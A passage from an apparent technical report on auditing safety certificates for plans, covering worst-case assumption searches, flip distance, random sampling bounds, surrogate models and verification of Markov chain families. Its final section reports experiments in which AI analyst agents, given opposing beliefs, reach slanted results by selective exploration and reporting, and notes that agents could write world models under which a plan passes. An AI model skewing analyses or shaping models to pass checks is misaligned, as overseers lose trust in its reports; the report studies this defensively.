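2. Choose starting combinations spread across the assumption space, and add the baseline.
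3. Run the verifier on each combination and calculate its score.
4. Create new candidates from the best ones, by mixing and changing them or by stepping uphill.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the best score stops improving or the budget runs out.
6. Restart from step 2 with different random choices, several times, and merge the results.
7. For every candidate with a positive harm margin, check the admissibility rule exactly and run the verifier again. Those that pass are witnesses.

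The strength of the penalty matters. Suppose operators who face more upsets are better practised, so L (upsets per year) and r can't both be very high. The admissibility rule might then be L × r ≤ 0.1. With all four assumptions at their upper ends, L × r is 0.2, so the rule excludes that combination, which has a harm margin of 8.3. The worst admissible combinations have a margin of about 3.6, for example with L at its baseline and the other three at their upper ends.

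Let v be the relative excess over the rule, with v = 1 at the upper corner. With λ = 2, the corner scores 6.3 and beats every admissible combination, so the search settles on a case that the reviewer must reject. With λ = 10, the corner scores −1.7 and the search moves back into the admissible space. The outcome changes at λ ≈ 4.65, but an auditor can't know that number in advance for a real model. Step 7 catches the false witness, but by then the search may have used its whole budget outside the admissible space.

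Restarts are necessary because these searches rely on chance. EMA Workbench shows five searches for good lake policies, each with about 5,000 runs. Each search returned between 16 and 41 solutions, and merging the five sets left 34. In a longer test with about 50,000 runs per search, measures of progress levelled off at similar values in all five, which is reasonable evidence that more runs would have changed little.

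The choice of optimiser depends on the world model. Costa-Alves and colleagues explain that gradient-free methods work on any model and can explore the whole space, but they need many runs and aren't guaranteed to find the optimum. Gradient-based methods follow the slope of the score and need far fewer runs. However, they require a smooth model, and they need several starting points because each search stops at the best point nearby. Costa-Alves and colleagues rewrote World3 so that a computer could calculate its gradients, and solved optimisation problems with it in minutes on one processor core. They were looking for good policies, but a search over assumptions could use the same gradients.

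An optimiser has no slope to follow where the harm margin is flat. In the invented leak model, where Y = X₁ + 2J and a leak needs both X₂ and X₃ above 0.99, the margin doesn't change as X₂ and X₃ approach 0.99. The optimiser would push X₁ to its maximum and stall at Y = 1, half the limit. It would then find the leak only by luck or by trying the corners. The auditor could instead score something that changes earlier, such as the smaller of X₂ and X₃. In a plant, this might be the pressure in a pipe rather than the harm after the pipe bursts. This would require access to the model's inner workings and some idea of how a failure might develop.

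An optimiser's runs also cluster where the score is high, so an auditor shouldn't use them to calculate the coverage and density of a PRIM box.

### When one run finds the worst case

Harm from the original plant rises with each of the four assumptions. (It rises with b because p, the failure probability of one channel, is far below one half.) If the assumptions' ranges are independent, the worst case is therefore the run with every assumption at its upper end, and no search is needed to find it.

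This shortcut fails for the storage tank, which is safe when both flows are at their highest values. An auditor could find both the overflow and the dry pump by testing every corner, but a hill-climbing search that started near one failure might never find the other.

Sometimes the worst case isn't at a corner. Methane burns in air only at concentrations between about 5% and 15%. If the uncertain assumption is the methane concentration in a room after a leak, and it could be anywhere from 1% to 30%, a verifier would find no explosion at either end of the range, even though one could happen in between.

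*Automatic scenario generation for efficient solution of robust optimal control problems* (2023) shows that testing only the ends of an uncertain parameter's range can miss a failure, even in a linear control system. In one example, the next state is c times the current state plus a control input, and the system is safe while its state is zero or below. The value of c is unknown but lies between −1 and 0. The system starts at −1, and the plan applies inputs of −1 and then −0.1. After one step the state is −c − 1, which is never above zero. After two steps it is −c² − c − 0.1, which equals −0.1 at both ends of the range but 0.15 at c = −0.5, where the plan is unsafe. Each step is linear in the state, but the second step multiplies by c again, so the state after two steps is quadratic in c.

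A world model that simulates many steps can behave like this for any of its parameters. Testing only the ends of the ranges isn't enough unless someone can show that harm only rises or only falls as each assumed value increases.

### How many decisions have to change?

A worst-case search doesn't measure how little has to change before the certificate fails. *Minimum Specification Perturbation* (Dang, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) develops a measure of this for causal claims, such as "this programme raises earnings". The measure is the smallest number of decisions an analyst would have to change before the same data stop supporting the claim.

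The analyst lists the decisions, gives each a finite set of options and marks the option used in the published analysis. Let s be any admissible set of choices and s⁰ the published one. The distance between them is the number of decisions on which they differ:

c(s) = number of decisions k for which s_k ≠ s⁰_k.

The Minimum Specification Perturbation (MSP) is the smallest c(s) among the analyses that don't support the claim. If every analysis on the list supports it, the MSP is infinite.

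Dang and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical claim that an effect is positive. The analyst chooses which covariates (control variables) to include and whether to use ordinary least squares (OLS) or inverse probability weighting (IPW), which reweights people to make the groups comparable.

| Analysis | Covariates | Estimator | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | basic | OLS | 100 to 600 |
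| Change covariates | full | OLS | −40 to 200 |
| Change estimator | basic | IPW | 80 to 500 |
| Change both | full | IPW | −300 to −30 |

Changing the covariates alone gives an interval that contains zero, so the data no longer support the claim and the MSP is one. Both changes are needed to get an interval entirely below zero, which supports the opposite claim. Dang and colleagues report the two distances separately, here as (1, 2), because an analyst who looked only for intervals containing zero could miss a case where the interval moves from entirely above zero to entirely below it. In 81.5% of the trials in a simulation with a weak true effect, no analysis on the list gave an interval containing zero, yet every one of those trials included a significant reversal.

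### The job-training data

Dang and colleagues applied the measure to the LaLonde data, from the job-training programme that Okubo also examined. Their first test compared participants with people from a general population survey. The baseline analysis, a linear regression with basic covariates, estimated the programme's effect on earnings at −$3,807, with a 95% interval from −$4,933 to −$2,654. They listed four decisions, which allowed 12 admissible analyses. Eight of these supported the claim that the programme lowered earnings.

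Two thirds of the analyses therefore agreed with the baseline, but a single change removed its support. Using the full set of covariates gave an estimate of +$879, with an interval from −$280 to $2,077. Getting a significant positive effect required three changes.

The nearest witness doesn't show which analysis is right. Dang and colleagues note that if the full covariates are the better choice, the change corrects a bias in the baseline. That seems likely here, since a randomised experiment found that the programme raised earnings. Similarly, a flip distance of one may mean that a safety certificate is fragile or that its baseline was wrong.

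A witness can also reveal a hidden assumption. In another test, Dang and colleagues applied a published method to the randomised data, dividing people into three groups by their chance of taking part. The estimated effect was $1,610, with an interval from $459 to $3,201. When they changed only the estimator, matching each participant with one similar non-participant, the estimate fell to $374, with an interval from −$1,121 to $4,138.

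The claim lost support because of the matching software's rule for breaking ties, which nobody had listed as a decision, rather than because of matching itself. Of the 185 participants, 108 had several equally good matches, and the software took the first. As a result, it used only 59 of the 260 non-participants, and five of those 59 carried 46% of the weight. When Dang and colleagues shared the weight equally among tied matches, the estimate rose to $1,785, with an interval from $157 to $3,230, which again supported the claim.

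### Longer lists can only lower the distance

The measure covers only the decisions on the list. Dang and colleagues prove how the distance can change when someone extends it. Let D be the distance on the original list and D* the distance on a longer one. Suppose the original list already includes every possible analysis that makes at most k changes to the baseline. Then

min(D, k + 1) ≤ D* ≤ D.

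The upper bound holds because the old witness is still on the longer list, at the same distance. For the lower bound, suppose the longer list had a witness at a distance less than both D and k + 1. It would make at most k changes, so it would already have been on the original list, and D would have been smaller.

If D is one, the theorem doesn't require the list to be complete. Enlarging the list can't raise the distance above one, and the distance can't fall to zero because the baseline still supports the claim. A distance of two could fall to one, since a single new decision might be enough to overturn the claim.

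The LaLonde data show both cases. Dang and colleagues raised the number of analyses from 12 to 54 by adding options for the same four decisions. The distance to an interval containing zero stayed at one. The distance to a significant positive effect fell from three to one, because one new set of covariates gave an estimate of $1,205, with an interval from $37 to $2,418.

Shorter lists of analyses can make a verdict look more robust than it is. When Dang and colleagues cut the larger list to four analyses, up to 58.3% of the resulting lists contained no witness, although the full list had one at distance one. This never happened with twelve analyses.

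The theorem requires every old analysis to stay at the same distance from the baseline and to support or fail to support the claim as before. So it covers additions to the list, but not cases where someone shows that the witness was inadmissible or wrongly implemented.

### Adapting the distance to a safety verdict

Dang and colleagues designed the measure for causal claims, and an auditor would have to change several parts of it.

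| Part of the measure | Causal claim | Safety verdict |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The data and the effect that analysts want to estimate | The plan and the safety specification |
| What changes | The analyst's decisions | The world model's assumptions |
| What counts as failure | The interval contains zero or supports the opposite claim | H(π, a) > h |
| Available options | A finite list | Often continuous ranges |

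A verdict that is either safe or unsafe needs only one distance, because it has no equivalent of the opposite claim. Continuous ranges are harder to search, since no auditor can test every value. If harm only rises as each assumption increases, the auditor can test just the upper ends of the ranges. Otherwise, the auditor has to run a worst-case search for each set of assumptions that may change.

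If the verifier estimates harm by simulation, noise can make the verdict appear to flip when it hasn't. Dang and colleagues found a similar problem in data on the minimum wage. The lower end of one interval was −0.007 with 300 random resamples of the data, which removed support for a positive effect, but 0.249 with 4,000, which restored it. An auditor should therefore check any witness close to the limit with many more simulations.

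The most serious difficulty is deciding what counts as one assumption. Suppose the plant's owner divided b into three assumptions, for power cuts, fires and maintenance errors, each with a third of the original range. The flip distance would rise from two to three without any change to the plant. A critic could instead treat "a shared power supply that also feeds the displays, with b = 0.05" as a single option, which would reduce the distance to one. The theorem does not prevent either move, because regrouping the assumptions changes the distances of combinations already on the list. The auditor therefore has to fix both the way of counting and the admissibility rule before the search.

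Dang and colleagues count every decision equally, but they also let the analyst give each one its own weight, as long as the analyst does so without looking at the data. An auditor could give a high weight to an assumption backed by good evidence and a low weight to a guess.

### The plant's flip distance

To find a flip distance, an auditor tests each change alone, then every pair, and so on, stopping at the first witness. This saves many runs when the distance is small. The separate tests of the plant's four assumptions all passed, so its flip distance is at least two. Each of the six pairs puts two assumptions at the upper ends of their original ranges and keeps the other two at the baseline.

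| Assumptions changed | Harmful events per year | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| b and r | 1.08×10⁻⁴ | 216% |
| b and p | 4.65×10⁻⁵ | 93% |
| b and L | 4.32×10⁻⁵ | 86% |
| p and r | 4.0×10⁻⁵ | 80% |
| L and r | 2.0×10⁻⁵ | 40% |
| L and p | 1.6×10⁻⁵ | 32% |

Only b and r together overturn the certificate, so the flip distance is two. Because harm rises with every assumption, this result holds across the full ranges, not only at their upper ends.

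The auditor can then look for milder values. Dang and colleagues recommend this follow-up for any decision whose options have a natural order. With r at 0.5, b only has to exceed 4.1% to overturn the verdict. A more moderate pair, b = 0.07 and r = 0.32, also just overturns it, at 5.03×10⁻⁵, and would be much harder for the owner to dismiss as extreme.

Two other pairs come close to overturning the certificate. If the auditor raises the upper end of b's range to the 12% that Hauge and colleagues suggest for shutdown valves, changing b and p gives 5.4×10⁻⁵ and changing b and L gives 5.1×10⁻⁵. Both exceed the limit, so changing b along with any one of the other assumptions then overturns the certificate. Dang and colleagues advise keeping all the nearest witnesses and separating the decisions that change in every one from those that change in only some. Here b changes in all three, so better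 evidence about shared failures would help most in settling whether the certificate holds.

Extending the range of b further, to 0.25, reduces the flip distance to one, because changing b alone then gives 5.1×10⁻⁵. The Bayesian rule admitted that value when the required confidence was 99.5%. Once a reviewer accepts it, adding to the assumption space cannot raise the distance again, but better evidence can, by removing values from the space. With a maintenance log of 200 channel failures, none of them shared, the statistical cut-off limited b to about 0.015. The flip distance then rises to three, because no pair of changes is enough to overturn the verdict.

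### Which target should an auditor choose?

The plant's worst case requires four extreme values at once, so the owner can object that they would never occur together. A regulator would have no obvious way to settle that objection and would not know which of the four values to investigate.

The nearest flip gives the two sides something specific to argue about. If maintenance records or drills rule out high values of either b or r, they rule out that witness too. The worst case is more useful when it is safe, because then no combination in the assumption space can overturn the certificate, provided the search found the true maximum.

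A more distant flip can be more plausible than the nearest one. If all four assumptions move 40% of the way from their baselines to their upper ends, there are 0.28 upsets a year, each channel fails 1.4% of the time, 4% of channel failures are shared, and the operators fail to recover 26% of the time. None of these values is extreme, but the harm rate is 5.4×10⁻⁵ and the plan is unsafe. This witness changes four assumptions, so an auditor who only counted changes would rank it behind the one that changes b and r. A reviewer who suspects that the whole model is slightly optimistic might find it more convincing.

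An auditor can combine the two targets by searching for the worst case with one change, then with two, and so on. For the plant, the highest harm rates are 43% of the limit with one change, 216% with two, 465% with three and 930% with four. This shows how quickly the certificate's safety margin disappears as a critic disputes more of its assumptions.

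## How large an assumption space can be searched, and what does an empty search show?

The plant model has only four numerical assumptions, and harm rises with each of them, so a few runs can show whether any combination within their ranges is unsafe. A world model written by an AI system could easily contain fifty assumptions, with no such pattern in how they affect harm. If each has a baseline value and three admissible alternatives, there are 4⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. If the verifier takes a minute per run, a billion machines each running it a billion times faster would still need about 2.4 million years to check them all.

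An auditor who limits the number of changes has far less to do. For up to three changes, the count is

1 + (50 × 3) + (1,225 × 9) + (19,600 × 27) = 540,376.

There are 50 ways to choose one assumption out of fifty, 1,225 ways to choose two and 19,600 ways to choose three. The chosen assumptions can then be changed in 3, 9 or 27 ways, respectively.

| Changes allowed | Combinations | One machine | A thousand machines |
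|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2 | 11,176 | 8 days | 12 minutes |
| At most 3 | 540,376 | 375 days | 9 hours |
| At most 4 | 19 million | 36 years | 13 days |
| At most 5 | 534 million | 1,015 years | 1 year |

Researchers who check every combination usually work on a much smaller scale. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a study of how trade with China affects news coverage of China. It varied six decisions, which gave 144 combinations.

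### How many random runs does it take to hit a failure?

An auditor can also sample combinations at random. If a share f of the space is unsafe, one run misses the unsafe part with probability 1 − f, and k independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this must be no more than 0.05, so

k ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3/f.

That is about 3,000 runs if one combination in a thousand is unsafe, and three million if one in a million is. At a minute per run, 3,000 runs take about two days on one machine, and three million take the same time on a thousand machines.

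The number of assumptions doesn't appear in the formula, which makes sampling attractive for models with many assumptions. Suppose a flip occurs whenever three of the fifty assumptions take particular values, regardless of the other 47. If each assumption's four options are equally likely, one combination in 64 (1/4³) is unsafe, and 191 random runs have a 95% chance of finding the flip. But if the other 47 must also stay at the baseline, only one combination in 10³⁰ is unsafe, and random sampling will practically never find it. Checking every combination with at most three changes would find the flip in both cases.

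A random run also changes about 37 of the fifty assumptions, and any reviewer would be reluctant to accept a witness with that many changes. The auditor can restore the changed assumptions to the baseline one at a time and keep each restoration that leaves the plan unsafe. This takes fewer than fifty further runs.

The share f depends on the distribution from which the auditor samples. In the invented leak model, a leak needs X₂ and X₃ both above 0.99. Under uniform sampling, f is one in 10,000 and the auditor needs about 30,000 runs. If the distribution instead puts each variable above 0.99 one time in ten, f is one in 100 and about 300 runs are enough. If it does so one time in a thousand, f is one in a million and the auditor needs about three million runs. The model and its unsafe region are the same in all three cases, so whoever picks the distribution can make a failure easy or nearly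 impossible to find without removing any combination from the assumption space.

When several bounds are computed from the same sample, each must be looser for all of them to hold at a given confidence. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (Chi, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) studies network protocols and similar systems with uncertain probabilities. The researchers used an approximation that takes little compute to mark the settings that might break each of 28 requirements, then checked 256 fresh random settings exactly, looking for violations outside the marked regions. They found none for 27 of the requirements. If they had needed only one bound, finding no such violations in 256 settings would have let them conclude with 95% confidence that these violations fill at most 1.2% of the space. They report a bound of 3.1% because they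 wanted 97.5% confidence that all 84 bounds computed from the sample held at once.

### Discarding assumptions that seem not to matter

If screening shows that only eight of the fifty assumptions matter, 4⁸ or 65,536 combinations remain, and a thousand machines can check them in just over an hour. If twenty matter, about 10¹² combinations remain, and the same machines need roughly 2,100 years. So screening makes a complete search possible only when it discards most of the assumptions.

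Barbedienne and colleagues describe an adaptive form of Morris screening that is less likely to discard an assumption behind a flip, because it repeats the test more often for assumptions that look unimportant. They also describe a faster method, *sequential bifurcation*, in which the auditor changes a whole group of assumptions at once, discards the group if the output hardly changes, and otherwise splits it and tests the parts. The model must be roughly linear, and the auditor must know in advance which direction is worse for each assumption. Without that knowledge, an auditor of the storage tank might raise inflow and outflow together, see that the tank stays safe, and discard the only two assumptions that matter.

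### Replacing the verifier with a fast approximation

An emulator, also called a *surrogate model*, can evaluate millions of combinations in the time the verifier takes for a few, but fitting it requires verifier runs. Francom and Nachtsheim recommend, as a rule of thumb, Gaussian process emulators when 10 to 100 runs per input are available, and other types when 100 to 1,000 are. For fifty assumptions, that is 500 to 50,000 runs.

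An audit of a verdict needs accuracy only near the safety limit, since a large error far from the limit doesn't change the verdict. *Active learning* uses this fact. The analyst fits a surrogate, uses it to choose the next combination from a pool of candidates, runs the real model on it, and refits the surrogate (*Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis*, 2025). *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) keeps only the candidates whose predicted output lies within a set distance of the limit, because a second, local surrogate can be more accurate in this buffer zone.

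This works badly if the surrogate puts the limit in the wrong place. If 1,000 random runs of the leak model produced no leak, a surrogate fitted to them would predict Y = X₁, which never exceeds 1, while the limit is 2. A buffer zone of width 0.5 around the limit would then contain no candidates, and the auditor would have nowhere to refine. The auditor must therefore take some candidates from regions where the surrogate predicts safety.

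Better error estimates only partly help with this. *AK-MCS-C2* (2026) adds conformal prediction, which sets the width of the error band from the surrogate's actual errors on runs left out of the fit. The guarantee holds however those errors are distributed, and the method classifies cases near the limit more reliably. But if none of the runs includes a leak, the observed errors are tiny, which makes the band very narrow.

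Some surrogates come with a formal guarantee. In the method that Chi and colleagues use, the analyst fits a polynomial to random runs and obtains an error margin. With confidence 1 − η, the polynomial is within that margin on all but a share ε of the space, if the number of runs is at least

(2/ε) × [ln(1/η) + m + 1],

where m is the number of terms in the polynomial. A quadratic in four assumptions has 15 terms, and one in fifty assumptions has 1,326. With ε = 1% and η = 5%, the first takes about 3,800 runs and the second about 266,000.

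If the polynomial surrogate plus its margin stays below the safety limit everywhere, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the space is unsafe. But 299 random runs of the verifier itself, all safe, would support the same statement. The surrogate is worth the extra work because the auditor can use it to find where the harm is highest and look for a witness there.

Chi and colleagues also found that, at the sample sizes the guarantee requires, the fitted polynomials could have huge coefficients and predict new cases poorly. They added a penalty on large coefficients, gave up the formal guarantee for the result, and relied on the 256 fresh checks instead. Their procedure handled models with up to 3.3 million states within 30 minutes. However, their sample sizes imply only one to three uncertain parameters per model, so the study gives little evidence about models with fifty.

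### Steering the runs towards a failure

The optimisers described earlier also save runs by concentrating on promising combinations, as does *importance sampling*, which estimates how common failures are. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) describes sampling from a distribution that favours rare failures and then correcting for that bias. In the leak model, if an auditor samples X₂ and X₃ independently so that each exceeds 0.99 one time in ten, about one run in 100 will leak. Leaks are then a hundred times as common as under uniform sampling, so each counts for only 0.01, which gives the correct estimate of one in 10,000.

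Analysts often use a surrogate to choose the favoured region. If the surrogate misses a second unsafe region, the sampler will rarely draw samples from it, and the estimate can be too low yet look precise.

We can sometimes prove how close an optimiser came to the worst case. DIRECT, short for "dividing rectangles", splits the space into boxes and keeps subdividing those that look bad or remain large. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on the gap between the value DIRECT finds and the true optimum, provided the output can't change faster than a known rate. DIRECT solved fewer of the 2,997 benchmarks than the rival optimiser, but where both succeeded it was usually faster and often found slightly better values, which is a reason to run more than one optimiser.

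If we know the maximum rate at which harm can change as the assumptions vary, one safe run also shows that nearby settings are safe, but this helps much less when there are many assumptions. Suppose every range is scaled to length 1, and changing each assumption by up to d changes harm by at most 2d times the limit. A run with harm at half the limit then shows that harm stays within the limit throughout a box extending 0.25 in every direction. If every run came out at half the limit, 16 such boxes would cover the space of four assumptions, while fifty assumptions would take 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. The maximum rate is itself an assumption, like the bound on simulator error that Huang and colleagues need. The leak model has no such rate because its output jumps.

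### Checking a whole set of models at once

Some verifiers can prove a plan safe for infinitely many models in one run. They work on *Markov chains*, which describe a system as a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to another. An *interval* Markov chain gives each probability a range. In a *parametric* Markov chain, the probabilities are formulas with shared parameters, so changing one parameter changes every probability that depends on it.

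*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a system reaches a target state with probability p(1 − p)q, where p lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and q between 0.6 and 0.7. The task is to prove that this probability stays below 20%. The maximum is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 17.5%, so the claim holds.

The interval version does not account for the link between p and 1 − p. It takes the highest value of each, 0.6 and 0.7, and gets 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 29.4%, a false alarm. The verifier then splits the range of p. For p between 0.3 and 0.4, the bound is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 19.6%, which proves that part safe. For p between 0.4 and 0.6, the bound is 25.2%, so that part must be split again. The whole proof takes at least six interval checks.

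This can take little work when the margin is comfortable, as the plant example shows. Suppose L and p stay at or below their baselines, while b can rise to 0.1 and r to 0.2. A verifier that treats b and 1 − b as independent gets an upper bound of 0.2 × 0.2 × (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.01²) = 4.4×10⁻⁵. This is slightly above the true maximum but below the limit of 5×10⁻⁵, so one calculation covers every combination in those ranges.

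When a set-based verifier fails, it usually raises a false alarm or runs out of time, which is safer than missing a flip. Its running time is hard to predict. Checking an interval chain takes polynomial time, but for parametric chains the problem is as hard as showing that a polynomial in many variables has no real root. Heck and colleagues first merged steps that depend on the same parameter, which reduced the number of splits. On one benchmark, their tool proved a case with 100 parameters in two seconds, but without the merging it reached its one-hour limit on a case with only five.

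The method can also work when an assumption is a choice between structures. Heck and colleagues checked 65,536 variants of a power-management controller, each with two continuous parameters, in 0.62 seconds. Checking the variants one by one took 698.51 seconds.

Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, searched much larger families. Their verifier first picks the worst choice separately in each state, even where a real model would have to make the same choice in all of them. If the probability still doesn't exceed the threshold, it discards the whole family. Otherwise it splits the family and repeats the test. It decided one family of 1.8×10¹⁴ chains in 21 seconds, but reached its 15-minute limit on another that was 200 times smaller, so the number of combinations is a poor guide to difficulty. Earlier work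 had represented families of more than 10¹⁰⁰ chains, which is far more than 4⁵⁰, but representing a family is much easier than deciding it.

None of the chains in those family benchmarks had more than about 2,000 states. Chi and colleagues handled models with millions of states but only a few parameters, while Češka and colleagues handled vast families of small models. A world model for a real plant might need both millions of states and a vast family of variants.

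An apparent proof can be wrong if the arithmetic is unreliable. In Češka and colleagues' tests on 318 benchmarks, an older method using ordinary floating-point arithmetic gave wrong results on 171. An auditor who wants to claim a proof should therefore use exact arithmetic or a method with guaranteed error bounds.

### What an auditor can claim after finding nothing

Böhme (2018) reports in *Assurance in Software Testing* that people who run automated software tests ask what assurance they get from a campaign that exposes no bugs. The assurance from an empty search over assumptions depends on the search method.

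| How the auditor searched | What finding no flip supports |
|---|---|
| Every listed combination, singly or in sets | No listed combination overturns the certificate |
| Every combination with at most three changes | The flip distance on this list is at least four |
| 3,000 random runs | With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of combinations are unsafe, weighted by the sampling distribution |
| An optimiser with restarts | This optimiser found no flip within its budget |

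A complete search justifies the strongest claim, provided that the verifier returned a verdict for every combination of assumptions. Any combination on which it crashed or timed out is still unchecked. Linde and colleagues note that researchers usually leave such failures out of published reports, but an auditor should list them. If a set-based search runs out of time, the auditor can still report which parts of the space the search has proved safe.

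The claim about flip distance is also proved, but it doesn't cover small shifts in many assumptions at once. A search limited to three changes would miss the plant's witness that moved all four assumptions 40% of the way. Adding assumptions to the list can also lower the flip distance, but can't raise it.

The statistical claim is that at most 0.1% of assumption combinations are unsafe. That translates into at most a 0.1% chance that the plan is unsafe only if the sampling distribution expresses what people actually believe about the assumptions. The claim also allows up to 10²⁷ witnesses in a space of 10³⁰ combinations. The developer has to fix the number of runs in advance. If one combination in a thousand is unsafe, a sample of 3,000 runs comes out clean about 5% of the time, so a developer who repeats the exercise with new random numbers, without reporting the earlier attempts, has an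 even chance of getting a clean sample within 14 attempts.

The bound means more when the samples come from the real world instead of a distribution the auditor made up. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) bounds the risk that a policy will fall short in a new environment, using sampled environments that were not used for training. The distribution can be unknown, as long as new environments come from the same one. This might suit a drone that flies in many kinds of weather, but an auditor of one chemical plant has no supply of similar plants to sample.

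An optimiser that finds nothing provides the weakest evidence, because its runs are not a random sample and the 3/f formula doesn't apply. For software testing, *STADS* (2018) estimates the chance that the next test will reveal a new program behaviour, treating each behaviour as a species. It uses the Good–Turing estimator, which divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of tests. If an auditor sorted 3,000 random runs of a world model by their sequence of events, and six sequences appeared only once, the next run would have about a 0.2% chance of showing a new sequence. The estimate assumes that the next run comes from the same source as the earlier ones, so it is unreliable when an optimiser keeps changing where it searches. A simpler way to test the optimiser is to alter the model so that it contains a known flip and see whether the optimiser finds it.

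### Assumptions that nobody listed

All four claims apply only to the listed space, so even a complete search can't rule out a danger that nobody wrote down, such as the power cut that disables the channels and the control room together. Faster search doesn't help, because the missing combination isn't among the 10³⁰ listed. As Linde and colleagues observe, any analysis may have infinitely many defensible options, so every list is a selection, and the choice of what to list can also affect the result.

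Omissions are especially likely where parts of a model connect. Barbedienne and colleagues point out that submodels can each be credible while their tolerable errors combine into an intolerable one. If the true contribution to harm from each of ten submodels is 15% higher than modelled, and the contributions multiply, the true harm is about four times the calculated figure. Someone listing assumptions one submodel at a time would record ten small, acceptable uncertainties and might miss that they could all err in the same direction.

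A wide enough set can cover some links that nobody thought of. If the verifier lets r take any value up to 1 whenever both channels fail, it covers every reason the operators might be unable to respond, including the power cut, without naming any of them. At the baseline, the plant's harm rate would be 2×10⁻⁵ and the plan would still pass. With b = 0.05, it would be 1.2×10⁻⁴ and the plan would fail, even if the control room has its own power supply. Because the interval method ignores links, it causes false alarms when a link limits the harm, but it also protects against unlisted links that would increase the harm.

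This works only for unknown relationships between quantities already in the model. If the model has no state for a fire in the neighbouring warehouse, or no variable for the toxic smoke it would produce, widening the ranges cannot add them.

### Would faster computers or cheaper AI help?

Faster hardware helps with the listed part, but how much depends on the method. With a thousand times more computing power, a search of fifty assumptions can go from three simultaneous changes to five, or random sampling can detect unsafe regions a thousand times smaller. A complete search that checks combinations one by one can cover only one more assumption for every fourfold increase in power. Better algorithms can achieve far more, as the jump from five parameters to 100 shows, and cheaper AI may well speed up their development. AI could also translate a world model into a form that a set-based verifier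 accepts, although each translation adds its own assumptions.

Only new ideas about what could go wrong reduce the number of unlisted assumptions, and AI agents may be able to supply those ideas. Once someone lists an assumption, computing power can help test it. But nobody can count the assumptions still missing, so the fraction that a hundred new suggestions has removed is unknown.

Lengthening the list of assumptions adds relatively little computation if the search is limited to a few changes at a time. Adding ten assumptions to the original fifty multiplies the full space by about a million, but raises the number of combinations with at most three changes only from 540,376 to 940,051. An auditor with enough computing power to go from three changes to four could instead stay at three and extend the list from fifty assumptions to about 160. If the model's authors wrote the first fifty,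 it is probably better to use the extra computing power to test 110 assumptions they didn't think of.

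## What happens when AI agents choose or search the assumptions?

AI agents can propose assumptions that a model's authors missed, but a developer can use the same agents to write a model under which its plan passes. The closest evidence for either use comes from 2026 experiments on AI data analysts, which concerned statistical claims, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, rather than safety certificates. An analyst has a fixed dataset and many defensible ways to model it, much as someone building a world model has a fixed plan and many defensible assumptions. The comparison is loose because an engineer can often settle a question by inspecting the wiring, while a social scientist usually has no such check, so analysts may have more freedom to choose their assumptions than engineers do.

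Human analysts already often reach different results from the same data. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind a claim from each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a tolerance.

### Opposing beliefs, the same data

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) chose four questions on which researchers disagree: whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question they wrote two short statements of opposing beliefs and gave each statement to 20 AI agents. All the agents working on a question received the same data and the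 same instruction to analyse it rigorously. The instructions did not ask for a particular result.

Each agent worked in ten rounds. In every round it fitted ten statistical models, reviewed its earlier results and decided what to try next. After 100 models, it chose one as its final report.

On the immigration question, the AI agents can be compared with people, because 42 human research teams with known views had analysed the same surveys. The teams estimated how support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Estimates from pro-immigration teams were on average 2.8 percentage points higher than those from anti-immigration teams. The gap between the two groups of AI agents was 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. On the other three questions, the agents also diverged in line with their stated beliefs.

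Miao and colleagues checked whether the data caused the gap by shuffling the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two groups still reached opposing conclusions, although the gap shrank to 0.8 points. This remaining gap must have come from the agents' choices.

An AI reviewer from a different company passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), with no significant difference between the opposing sides. People with doctoral-level training in statistics then reviewed a sample of 40, with three reviewers per report, and a majority passed 31 (78%). The human result is less reliable than it looks, because the average reviewer passed only 69% and agreement between reviewers was weak. But the gaps above were calculated without the reports that the AI reviewer failed, so obvious errors don't explain the gaps.

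Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

### Exploration and selection

Because the researchers logged all 100 models from every agent, they could see where the bias came in. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. Their results then diverged as they explored different kinds of model. The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Models that used the number of immigrants already living in a country (the stock) tended to give negative effects, while models that used the number of new arrivals (the flow) tended to give positive ones. Pro-immigration agents used flows more often and stocks less often than anti-immigration agents did.

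The logs also show how this happened. Two agents with opposing beliefs ran almost the same simple regression and found mostly small negative effects. The anti-immigration agent recorded this as a consistent negative finding, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and decided to adjust for them in the next round.

Choosing which model to report then widened the gap. On all four questions, the model an agent finally reported fitted its stated belief better than the average model from its last round.

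Something similar could happen with the chemical plant. Suppose an agent expects the plan to pass but gets an unsafe verdict with b, the share of common failures, at 0.12 and r, the chance that the operators fail to recover, at 0.2. It might look for reasons the field data on shutdown valves don't apply to this plant. If it had tried b = 0.05 first, the plan would have passed and the agent would have had no reason to look further. Both decisions are reasonable, but the agent rechecks its assumptions only when the verdict is unsafe.

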